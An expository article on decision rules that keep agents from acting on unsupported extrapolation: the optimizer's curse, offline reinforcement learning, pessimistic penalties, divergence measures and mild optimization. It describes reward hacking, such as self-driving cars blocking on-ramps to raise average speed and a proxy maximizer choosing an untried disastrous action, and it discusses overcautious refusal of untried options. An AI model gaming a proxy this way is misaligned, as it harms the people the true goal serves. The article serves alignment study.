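# Pessimism, quantilization, robust optimization and Bayesian risk aversion as rules for not acting on unsupported extrapolation

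## The setting: choosing when estimates reach beyond the data

Pessimism, quantilization, robust optimization and Bayesian risk aversion are four families of decision rules for agents (computer programs that choose actions) that must act on incomplete evidence. An agent that estimates the value of each action from data and takes the one with the highest estimate tends to choose actions that have little data and estimates that are too high. Pessimism subtracts a penalty from every estimate, and the penalty is larger where the evidence is weaker. Quantilization draws an action at random from the higher-estimated part of a distribution of trusted behaviour. Robust optimization chooses the action with the least bad worst result across all the worlds or goals that the agent treats as possible. Bayesian risk aversion assigns probabilities to those possibilities and gives the bad ones more weight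 than their probabilities alone would.

The problem is easiest to see in offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and aims to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It ordinarily learns by trying actions, but in the offline version, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it trains on a fixed record of data collected once, with no new trials. They want this because trials are expensive in robotics and education, and a bad trial in driving or medicine can hurt people. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that an action outside the record can get an arbitrarily high estimate because no data contradict it, and the agent cannot correct the mistake by trying the action.

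The people or older systems whose behaviour was recorded chose some actions often, some rarely and some never. Their probabilities of choosing each action form the base distribution, or reference policy. Its support is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. The exact support is hard to determine from a finite record. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) count an action as supported only if its share of the record exceeds a small threshold. They describe caution about unsupported actions as the field's dominant design principle, but dispute it for agents that keep learning after release, because an action that such an agent has nearly ruled out may be hard to recover later. An agent limited to the existing record has no later chance to learn about unsupported actions.

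Designers want an agent to maximize the true reward, which it cannot fully observe. The agent can instead compute a proxy reward, which is either a hand-written formula or an estimate learned from data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars that help regulate traffic. The true reward is short commutes for everybody, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely while the rest wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

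Writing a better proxy may not be enough to prevent this. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can never rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They proved that if the agent may choose among all randomized policies, a proxy meets this condition only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The condition is strict, and a proxy that fails it may do no harm in practice, but much still depends on the rule by which the agent uses its proxy.

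Limited data and a badly chosen reward are different problems, and mathematical results about one do not automatically apply to the other. In both cases, though, the proxy is roughly right where the base distribution puts its probability and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Choosing the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to select an overestimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

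*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof. The option with the highest estimate has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option, and at most as high a true value. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the overestimate on the truly best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, argues that the decision may be fine even though the decision-maker overestimates its value. If all the estimates are equally noisy, and nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. It may not be when some estimates are noisier than others.

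Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate the problem with a single decision among several actions, where the agent estimates each action's value by its average recorded reward. If single rewards vary with a standard deviation of one, the average over N trials has an error of about one divided by the square root of N. The estimate for an action with 10,000 trials is therefore off by about 0.01, and the estimate for an action with one trial by about 1. The second action can easily have the higher estimate only because it has been tried so little. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. The agent uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose an action, so it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

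*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions, each of which yields a reward of 0 or 1. The first action yields 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the other 999 does so with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. The first action's average is almost certainly slightly below 1, while at least one of the others almost certainly yielded 1 on its only trial and so has a perfect average. The maximizer therefore nearly always chooses an action with an expected reward of 0.01 over one with an expected reward of 0.99, and more data on the better action would not help.

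Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound on the loss from maximizing a proxy. Write R for the true reward and P for the proxy. The value that the agent forgoes, compared with the truly best option, is at most

(true reward of the best option − highest proxy reward of any option) + (largest value of P − R over all options).

The first bracket stays small as long as one good option has an estimate that is not far too low. The second is small only if no option has an estimate that is far too high, so a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. This asymmetry is the main argument for preferring estimates that err on the low side, and it gets stronger as the number of options grows.

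The problem gets worse when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. The agent again picks that next action by taking the maximum over its estimates, and the record may contain no instance of anyone taking it in that situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the maximization selects overestimates, which the method then copies backward into the estimates for earlier steps.

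Language models show the same effect in a simpler setting. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied a common procedure in which a model writes N answers to a question, a second, imperfect model scores them, and only the top-scoring answer is used. The first model is the base distribution and the score is the proxy. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first as N grew and then declined, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high. Increasing N widens the search for a high score, and beyond some point the search mostly finds answers that the second model has overrated.

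### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which world one is in. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict any toss but has nothing more to learn about the coin. If the coin's bias is unknown, a few hundred tosses would remove most of the gambler's uncertainty about the bias. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter of single rewards around an action's average, which no amount of data removes. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between that average and the agent's estimate, which tends to shrink with more trials.

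When estimates reach beyond the data, the problem is ignorance rather than chance. Ni and colleagues describe this ignorance as a set of possible environments that agree on what the record covers and differ outside it. Avoiding every gamble does not address the problem, because an agent that does so may refuse a well-tested treatment that works for half of all patients and accept an untested one whose estimate happens to look steady.

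### Five actions and two possible worlds

Suppose an agent can take one of five actions, and two hypotheses about how good the actions are remain consistent with the evidence. Under Fine, which has probability 0.9, the rarer actions are very good. Under Trap, which has probability 0.1, they are bad or disastrous.

| Action | Base probability | Worth under Fine (0.9) | Worth under Trap (0.1) | Mean estimate (proxy reward) |
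|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.15 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| E | 0 | 20 | −60 | 12 |

The mean estimate weighs each hypothesis by its probability. For E it is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12. Each worth in the table is the true reward averaged over chance variation in outcomes, so the only uncertainty left is about which hypothesis is true. The hypotheses agree on A, B and C. They disagree on D, which has been tried too few times, with results too varied, to decide between them. They disagree most on E, which nobody has tried.

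A plain maximizer of the proxy reward picks E, whose estimate is more than twice the mean estimate of 5.8 for drawing from the base distribution. If Fine is true, the maximizer gets 20, which is more than estimated. If Trap is true, it gets −60, while the base distribution would have earned 5.35. That is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Choosing D under Trap would also be reward hacking, but on a far smaller scale.

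Repeating the choice does not bring the total closer to what the mean estimate implies, because the same hypothesis is true every time. An agent that takes E a hundred times without learning from the results ends with either 2,000 or −6,000, never the implied 1,200.

The proxy here is already a Bayesian average over the hypotheses. Smith and Winkler recommend such estimates to correct for the optimizer's curse, and the correction works if the probabilities are right. E's estimate is too low by 8 with probability 0.9 and too high by 72 with probability 0.1, so the errors average to zero. An agent that trusts the 0.9 and cares only about the average has no reason to avoid E. Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities in Bayesian corrections come from, and this objection is strongest for E, since the 0.9 isn't based on any trial of E. If the probability of Trap were 0.2, E's mean estimate would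 fall from 12 to 4, below that of every other action. A case against E has to rest on doubt about the probabilities, on unwillingness to bear the loss under Trap, or on some principle about untried actions as such.

### How far a policy has moved from the base distribution

Several of the rules depend on how far a new policy departs from past behaviour. The basic measure of this is the density ratio, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. The base distribution takes D 5% of the time, so a policy that always takes D has a density ratio of 1/0.05 = 20 on D.

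Two summaries of these ratios are widely used. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the average, also under the new policy, of the density ratio minus one. Both are zero when the policy has not changed.

| Policy | Density ratio on the action taken | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
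|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Always B | 3.33 | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| Always C | 6.67 | 1.90 | 5.67 |
| Always D | 20 | 3.00 | 19 |
| Always E | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The chi-squared column uses the formula from Laidlaw and colleagues. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula that gives half these values. Under either formula, chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. Lowering D's base probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 would raise the KL divergence of always taking D from 3.0 to 7.6, and the chi-squared divergence from 19 to 1,999.

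Huang, Zhan and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence because it tracks how well a proxy's accuracy under the base distribution carries over to a new policy. One plus this divergence is the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio under the new policy, which is low when the base distribution covers that policy well. The proxy's average error under the new policy is at most the square root of the product of the coverage coefficient and the mean squared error under the base distribution, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

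For the policy that always takes D, the coefficient is 20. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about A, B and C but wrong about D by 4.47, the square root of 20. Since D makes up 5% of past behaviour, the proxy's mean squared error under the base distribution is 1. A designer who checks the proxy against past behaviour therefore finds a typical error of 1, while an agent that always takes D gets an error of 4.47 every time. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues proved that for coefficients of 16 and above, every method has cases in which it falls short of a well-covered policy by at least a quarter of the coefficient's square root.

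The error on E has no limit. E's base probability is zero, so an error there adds nothing to the error the designer measures, whether it is 1 or 72.

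## What not acting on unsupported extrapolation could require

Refusing E seems sensible in the five-action example, but an agent could refuse it for several reasons, and those reasons lead to different choices elsewhere. An agent that avoids E because nobody has tried it would also refuse an untried medicine when every known treatment has failed, while one that avoids E because the possible loss is too large might accept the medicine. So we need to state more exactly what not acting on unsupported extrapolation requires.

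### Where the demand comes from

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) contains an early statement of the demand not to act on unsupported extrapolation in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The paper splits the demand into two research problems, conservative concepts and mild optimization. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed in 2014 that a system whose objective leaves out some variables will often set those variables to extreme values.

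A conservative concept is a deliberately narrow interpretation of a goal. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates it with numbers. A teacher tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and numbers far larger than any example. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and includes much less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" stays within the data, but an agent with a goal that narrow could never make anything new. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must build screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 of them. Under the narrowest concept it could build none, because it cannot copy any of the 10,000 exactly.

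Mild optimization limits how hard the agent searches. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent asked to paint one car pink should paint it and stop. Capping the reward at one pink car does not ensure this, because the agent can keep expending effort to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Letting it accept any plan with a probability of success above 0.95 allows extreme plans as well as modest ones. Taylor and colleagues describe quantilization, which Taylor had proposed in 2015, as a promising but incomplete solution.

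Offline reinforcement learning began without any such caution. Methods from 2003 to 2005 applied Q-learning directly to a fixed record, which worked on small problems with good coverage, according to Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that the approach could fail badly with neural networks. They trained two agents with the same algorithm and data to control a simulated hopping robot. The agent that had not chosen the actions in the data did much worse in every trial than the one that had. They called the unrealistic values that such agents assign to unseen actions "extrapolation error", and proposed restricting the agent to actions similar to those in the record.

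### Five requirements

The informal demand covers at least five requirements, which a decision rule can meet or fail separately.

1. Unsupported estimates have no pull. If the estimate of an untried action rises without new data on that action, the agent does not become more likely to choose it.
2. The loss against the baseline has a limit. The policy's expected true reward is at least that of the base distribution minus a stated amount L.
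3. Missing data do not count as proof of harm. If every familiar action is bad enough, the agent gives some untried action a positive probability.
4. Caution fades with evidence. As trials of an action accumulate, whatever the rule holds against it for lack of data shrinks toward zero.
5. The guarantee tolerates errors. If the agent's description of its uncertainty is slightly wrong, the guaranteed result gets only slightly worse.

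Under requirement 1, if a change in the agent's software raises E's estimate from 12 to 1,000 but still nobody has tried E, the agent should be no more likely to take E than before. A maximizer fails this test, sometimes by chance. Q-learning programs often start from random values, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximization may select an untried action merely because its starting value was high. A common, stricter version of the requirement forbids all actions outside the support.

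Requirement 2 compares the agent with the base distribution, which earns 5.35 under Trap. Always taking D earns 0 there, 5.35 less than the base distribution, and always taking E earns 65.35 less. A loss limit of L = 6 therefore permits D and rules out E. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a version of their method achieves L = 0 if every action has a fixed outcome and the agent starts from a situation in the record. Matching the base distribution is valuable if the record comes from an expert, but not if it comes from somebody who acts at random. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) contrasts records left by near-optimal experts with records that cover all actions equally. An agent can also achieve L = 0 by copying the base distribution, without improving on it.

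Requirement 3 matters because an agent may treat an unknown action as a bad one. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which studies scheduling, notes that a cautious learner with narrow data cannot distinguish poor actions from those it has never observed. Ni, Derman and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a two-armed gambling machine. The agent's data covered only one arm, which paid out half the time, and the agent then had 100 pulls. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always pulled the familiar arm, however good the other one was. An agent without the penalty tried the unfamiliar arm before settling on one. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the unfamiliar arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

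Requirement 4 would apply if somebody else tried E 10,000 times and it earned 20 on average. The agent should then be willing to take E, but it would keep refusing under a rule that still used the original base distribution, where E has a probability of zero. If nobody tries E, the agent has no reason to become less cautious about it. Ni and colleagues, in their position paper on agents that keep learning, favour trying an uncertain action when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from trying it. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds and one trial of E reveals which hypothesis is true. Under Trap, taking E once and C from then on earns −60 + 99 × 7 = 633. Taking C throughout earns 700, and taking E throughout earns −6,000. An agent that learns from its first trial of E therefore earns only 67 less than one that always takes C, provided it can recover from a single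 bad result.

Another way to get the evidence is to let someone more trustworthy try the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that sometimes lets a mentor, either a human or a policy the designers trust, choose for it. They proved that the agent's probability of deferring approaches zero over time and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, but their proof doesn't limit the losses before then.

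Requirement 5 concerns the agent's description of its own uncertainty. An error in the probability of Trap changes E's mean estimate but not C's, so a guarantee about C still holds. Leaving out a hypothesis can be more harmful. Taylor and colleagues discuss a learner that labels a picture only if all its remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a human. One hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank in the picture, and another is that the user cares about brightness. They disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks. If the designers had left out the hypothesis about tank type, the learner could have mislabelled the picture without asking. Its guarantees require one of its hypotheses to be correct. One method partly relaxes this assumption, but the number of human answers it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. No rule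 can withstand every error, so a guarantee of this kind has to specify which errors it covers and how large they may be.

### When every familiar action is bad

Suppose that a fault makes A, B, C and D worth −30 each, and that the agent knows this. Nobody has tried E, whose estimated value is now 0. If requirement 1 means never choosing an action outside the support, the agent must accept −30. But under requirement 3 it must give E a chance once the familiar actions are bad enough, so it cannot meet both requirements. If −30 is not bad enough, a worse fault will produce the same conflict.

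The weaker version of requirement 1 avoids the conflict. It prevents an unsupported estimate from attracting the agent to an action, but still lets the agent abandon the familiar actions when there is good evidence against them. A rule could value every untried action at −20, whatever its estimate. In the original example, the agent would then ignore E even if E's estimate rose to 1,000. Under the fault, it would take E, since −20 is better than −30. But no data support −20 either, and with −40 the agent would stay with the familiar actions even under the fault.

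A ban on untried actions has the same effect as giving them the lowest possible value, which is also an extrapolation. The record contains no trial of E, so it is no more evidence that E is terrible than that E is excellent. Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on a similar pessimistic extrapolation. For an event that has never happened, their agent considers a world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. No observation from before the event can distinguish the two worlds, so the agent has no evidence that the world without reward is the real one. It avoids the event because it prepares for the worst world it finds plausible.

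Defenders of pessimism can reply that the agent doesn't need to believe the worst to act cautiously, because taking a disastrous action may do permanent harm, while avoiding a good one only forgoes a gain. Commenters on Arbital's article about conservative concepts suggest training a classifier with a penalty 100 times as large for wrongly including something as for wrongly leaving something out.

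How far this reply justifies caution depends on the numbers. Suppose that, under the fault, E is worth 0 if it works and makes matters worse if it fails. If failure is worth −60, E beats the −30 from the familiar actions on average if it fails less than half the time. If failure is worth −3,000, E must fail less than 1% of the time. Without any trials of E, the agent has little basis for telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and accepting −30 may be reasonable. But if the familiar actions are certain to lead to disaster, the same reasoning favours trying E.

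Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied how often pessimism does better than optimism. A pessimist chooses the action whose value is highest at the low end of its plausible range, and an optimist goes by the high end. If the record covers some good actions well and no bad ones, the pessimist picks a good action and the optimist picks a bad untried one. The optimist does better if the record covers all the bad actions and none of the good ones, because it picks a good untried action while the pessimist picks a familiar bad one. This second situation is much rarer if chance decides which actions the record covers. By the paper's formula, when the record covers a random five out of ten actions well, the pessimist has the better guarantee with a probability of at least 251 in 252. This result is little help with a fault, which can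 make all the familiar actions bad at once.

A third approach is for the agent to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor when every option has the lowest possible value in the worst case. Arbital's article on conservative concepts suggests flagging the unfamiliar steps of a plan so that the user can check them. Both need somebody who is available in time and able to judge what to do.

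### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar consequences

A rule based only on whether each action is familiar may permit something dangerous and forbid something harmless. Swallowing fifty tablets in a row only repeats a familiar action, but the result may be unfamiliar and fatal. Walking to a shop by a new route is an unfamiliar action with a familiar result.

Fujimoto and colleagues wanted their agent to choose actions close to the recorded ones and to reach situations that the record covers. They gave priority to familiar actions, because the agent cannot predict where an action leads without relevant data. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) argues that extrapolation errors come from unfamiliar transitions between situations, not only from unfamiliar actions. It adds that methods that keep the agent close to recorded actions can do worse than ordinary Q-learning on a large record of random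 behaviour, where few actions are unfamiliar.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is about the consequences of an agent's actions. For any given event that has never happened before, within broad limits on its complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. The designers need not know how to describe the event. The result holds for each event individually but could not hold for all new events at once, because every complete history of the world is new. As a special case, such an agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take.

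An agent under such a ban can still behave differently from the mentor. In another of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. It still takes only actions the mentor takes, but it gets more reward on average than the mentor does.

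Arbital distinguishes a conservative goal from a conservative plan. A system with the goal of making a burrito could produce an ordinary one by building microscopic machines to assemble it, whereas a conservative planner would buy the ingredients and cook them. The goal also has to concern the burrito itself and not its appearance, because a poisoned burrito can look like a safe one.

Whichever of these an agent tries to keep familiar, it needs a way to judge familiarity. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. If the environment can change, an action that was safe for the mentor may no longer be safe for the agent, as the fault illustrates for A to D. Even an agent that repeats a recorded action must assume that the present situation resembles the recorded one in the ways that matter.

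## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A direct way to make an agent wary of poorly supported estimates is to lower them before it compares them. The agent gives each action the score

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

and takes the action with the highest score. The uncertainty is a number that grows as the evidence gets weaker, and λ (lambda) is a constant that the designers choose. With λ = 0 the agent is a plain maximizer. When the penalty is large enough for the true value to lie above the score with high probability, the score is a lower confidence bound.

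In the five-action example, the posterior standard deviation is a natural measure of uncertainty. It is zero for A, B and C because the hypotheses agree on their values. Under Fine, D is worth 1 more than its mean estimate, and under Trap it is worth 9 less, so its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9²) = 3. For E, the differences are 8 and 72, so the standard deviation is 24.

| Action | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
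|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 12 | 24 | 9.6 | 0 | −12 | −60 |

The agent picks E if λ is below 1/7, D if λ is between 1/7 and 2/3, and C for any higher λ, because C carries no penalty. The agent knows the values of both A and C, so it prefers C for its higher value, even though A is more than three times as likely under the base distribution.

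The penalty makes the agent less likely to act on an unsupported estimate, but a high enough estimate can still outweigh it. With λ = 1, the agent takes E once its estimate exceeds 31, unless its standard deviation rises too. A software change that raised the estimate to 1,000 would still lead the agent to try E. Keeping the penalty small helps, though, under the fault that makes A to D worth −30 each and leaves E with an estimate of 0. The agent tries E with λ = 1, where E scores −24, but accepts −30 with λ = 2, where E scores −48.

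### How large the penalty must be

Jin and colleagues give a condition for a penalty to provide a guarantee. The penalty on every action must be at least as large as the error in that action's estimate, with high probability over the data the agent might have received. The standard deviation is one possible penalty, but it may need a large λ to meet this condition.

Xiao and colleagues give a short argument that, if the condition holds, the agent loses at most twice the penalty on the truly best action. The chosen action's true value is at least its score, because its estimate is too high by no more than the penalty. Its score is at least as high as the best action's, because the agent chose the highest score. The best action's score is at most two penalties below its true value, one because the estimate may be that much too low and one because the agent subtracted the penalty.

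The bound does not include the penalty on any other action, so this agent, unlike a plain maximizer, needs good data on only one good option. Bad actions can remain almost untested without harm, as long as their penalties are large enough.

In the example, the penalties must be at least 9 for D and 72 for E to cover the errors under both hypotheses, which requires λ = 3. If Trap is true, C is the best action and has no penalty, so the bound guarantees that the agent loses nothing. If Fine is true, E is the best action, and the bound allows a loss of up to 144. The actual loss is 13, because the agent takes C, which is worth 7, instead of E, which is worth 20. With λ = 1, the penalties cover the errors only under Fine. The agent still picks C, but the bound no longer guarantees a good result under Trap.

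Buckman and colleagues compare the agent with every option, not only the best action, and use whichever comparison gives the tightest bound. An agent with no data on the best action therefore still does nearly as well as the best well-tested action. We can also compare the agent with the base distribution. With λ = 3, the average penalty under the base distribution is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and the agent earns at most 0.9 less than the base distribution. This meets the second requirement, a limit on the loss against the baseline.

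Buckman and colleagues also give a bound for an agent that subtracts only a fraction α of a sufficient penalty. Its loss is at most

smallest value of (shortfall of an option + (1 + α) × its penalty) + (1 − α) × largest penalty on any option.

The last term is zero when α = 1. In the example, λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/3, and the last term is 48. More pessimism reduces the danger from overestimated options but makes the agent more likely to pass up a good option whose value is uncertain. Buckman and colleagues expect the best α to be between 0 and 1.

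When the agent can count trials, it can calculate a sufficient penalty. For k actions with n trials each, Xiao and colleagues use √(2 ln(k/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 actions has 10,000 trials and the others have one each. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.04 for the well-tested action and 4.45 for each of the others. The well-tested action scores about 0.95 and none of the others can score above −3.45, so the agent correctly chooses the well-tested one. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the penalty.

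### Penalties over a sequence of decisions

Jin and colleagues extended the rule to sequences of decisions in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which works backward from the last decision. For each situation the agent might then be in, it estimates the reward of every action, subtracts the penalty to get a score, and takes the highest score as the situation's value. At each earlier decision, it scores an action by estimating its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations the action leads to, then subtracting another penalty. It keeps every score between zero and the largest reward still obtainable, so an action whose penalty exceeds its estimate scores zero.

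Since an action's score depends on the values of the situations it leads to, these lowered values also make the agent avoid familiar actions with unfamiliar consequences. In the tablet example, suppose the agent's description of its situation includes how many tablets the patient has already swallowed. If nobody in the record took more than ten, situations beyond ten have low values, and the actions that lead to them get lower scores.

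The guarantee for a single decision adds up over a sequence. If the penalties cover the errors, the agent's loss is at most twice the sum of the average penalties along the path the optimal policy would take. Over ten decisions with an average penalty of 0.05 each, the agent loses at most 1.

Jin and colleagues derive the bound by splitting the loss into overestimation along the agent's own path and underestimation along the optimal path. A large enough penalty removes the overestimation but not the underestimation. They prove that no method can eliminate the underestimation in one class of environments, because it comes from the limited information in the data about the optimal policy.

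In that class, rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features of the situation and action. Trial counts are then unnecessary, and the penalty is

β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where φ is the list of the action's features, Λ summarizes the features in the record, and β is a constant that grows with d and the number of decisions. The penalty is small if the record contains many examples that vary in the same features. An agent that has data on doses of 10 and 20 milligrams can therefore assign a small penalty to 15 milligrams, which nobody has tried. Whether this counts as supported extrapolation depends on whether the relationship really is linear. If it is, and the record covers the optimal path, the agent's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded sequences.

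Later work confirms that coverage of the good policy is what matters. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces pessimism through the lower-confidence-bound rule and measures coverage by comparing the record only with the optimal policy. For a single decision, this measure is the density ratio of the policy that always takes the best action. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) studies a single decision in varying situations. If the base distribution takes the optimal policy's action with a probability of at least p in every situation, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pn), where n is the number of records. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With p = 0.05, a record of 10,000 decisions is therefore about as informative as 500 decisions made by the optimal policy.

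### When optimism has the same guarantee

Xiao and colleagues found that whether pessimism is the best rule for a fixed record, as these results suggest, depends on which problems one compares. They studied agents that score an action by its average recorded reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried. A negative α makes the agent a pessimist, zero makes it a plain maximizer, and a positive α makes it an optimist that favours rarely tried actions.

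They proved that, for given trial counts, no rule can guarantee a loss below a constant divided by the square root of the smallest count. Every rule in the family achieves this limit up to logarithmic factors, as long as α is no further from zero than the usual lower or upper confidence bound requires. The pessimist, the plain maximizer and the optimist are therefore all minimax optimal in the technical sense that each has nearly the best possible worst case.

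The reason is that the least-tried action may be either excellent or terrible. In the worst case, a pessimist ignores an excellent action and an optimist takes a terrible one. The guarantee they share is also weak. When average rewards lie between 0 and 1, Xiao and colleagues' bound for these rules exceeds 1, and so excludes nothing, until every action has been tried more than 200 times.

The optimality results for pessimism do not conflict with this, because they group problems by how well the record covers the best action, whereas Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each action and let any action be the best, including the least-tried one. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) finds the lower confidence bound nearly optimal at every level of coverage when there are at least two situations. When there is only one situation and the record comes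 from an expert who takes the best action more than half the time, an agent learns faster by copying the expert's most common action than by using the lower confidence bound. Copying can fail when there are several situations, however large the record, because the expert's few mistakes may be concentrated in one of them.

Xiao and colleagues then proved that no rule is close to the best on every individual problem. Their proof uses pairs of mirrored problems. In one such pair, the first problem has two actions with average rewards of 1 and 0, and the second problem swaps those rewards. A rule biased toward one action does exceptionally well on the problem where that action has the higher average reward, but no single rule can do that well on both problems.

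The result is less damaging to pessimism than it sounds, because it concerns ratios of losses. If two actions' mean rewards differ by one, each action has been tried 100 times, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of one, an unbiased rule picks the wrong action with a probability below one in a trillion. A rule that adds 0.2 to the better action's average makes this mistake about 70,000 times less often, but designers would hardly care about the difference when both probabilities are so small.

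In other cases the choice of rule matters a lot. Xiao and colleagues simulated choices among 100 actions and confirmed that the pessimistic rule does best when the data cover a good action well, while the optimistic rule does best when the data cover all the actions except the good ones. With only two actions, each rule did best in half the cases.

To find a criterion that separates the rules, Xiao and colleagues divided the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. They defined this difficulty as the error that a good estimator would make even if the best action were known. The pessimistic rule's weighted loss is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. The weighted losses of the optimistic rule and plain maximization can exceed any such limit.

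The criterion largely restates the bound of twice the penalty on the best action, so it doesn't independently prove that pessimism is right. It gives a loss little weight if the data on the best action were poor and a lot of weight if they were good. A researcher who wants to discover new drugs might reject that weighting, since missing an excellent untested drug is the loss they want to avoid. Designers who don't want an agent to give up a well-tested option for an untested one have good reason to accept it. Under Trap, the weighting counts heavily against the maximizer, which takes E and gives up a certain 7 from C.

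### How designers build penalties

Trial counts are of little use to an agent that rarely sees the same situation twice. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet compute a useful measure of uncertainty for neural networks. The most common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different starting values or different samples of the data. Their estimates tend to be similar where they have data and to differ elsewhere, so the standard deviation of the estimates can serve as the penalty.

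Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use such a penalty but argue that an ensemble alone does not measure uncertainty well enough. Early in training, the networks have learned too little for their disagreement to be reliable, and the agent can exploit their errors. Deng and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the agent toward the recorded actions. They weaken this term as training goes on, regardless of the amount of evidence, so the trained agent depends mainly on the ensemble's disagreement.

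Designers of language models use ensembles in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of combining several reward models: their average, the lowest score among them, and the average minus λ times the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and penalizing it instead of the standard deviation changes the choice considerably.

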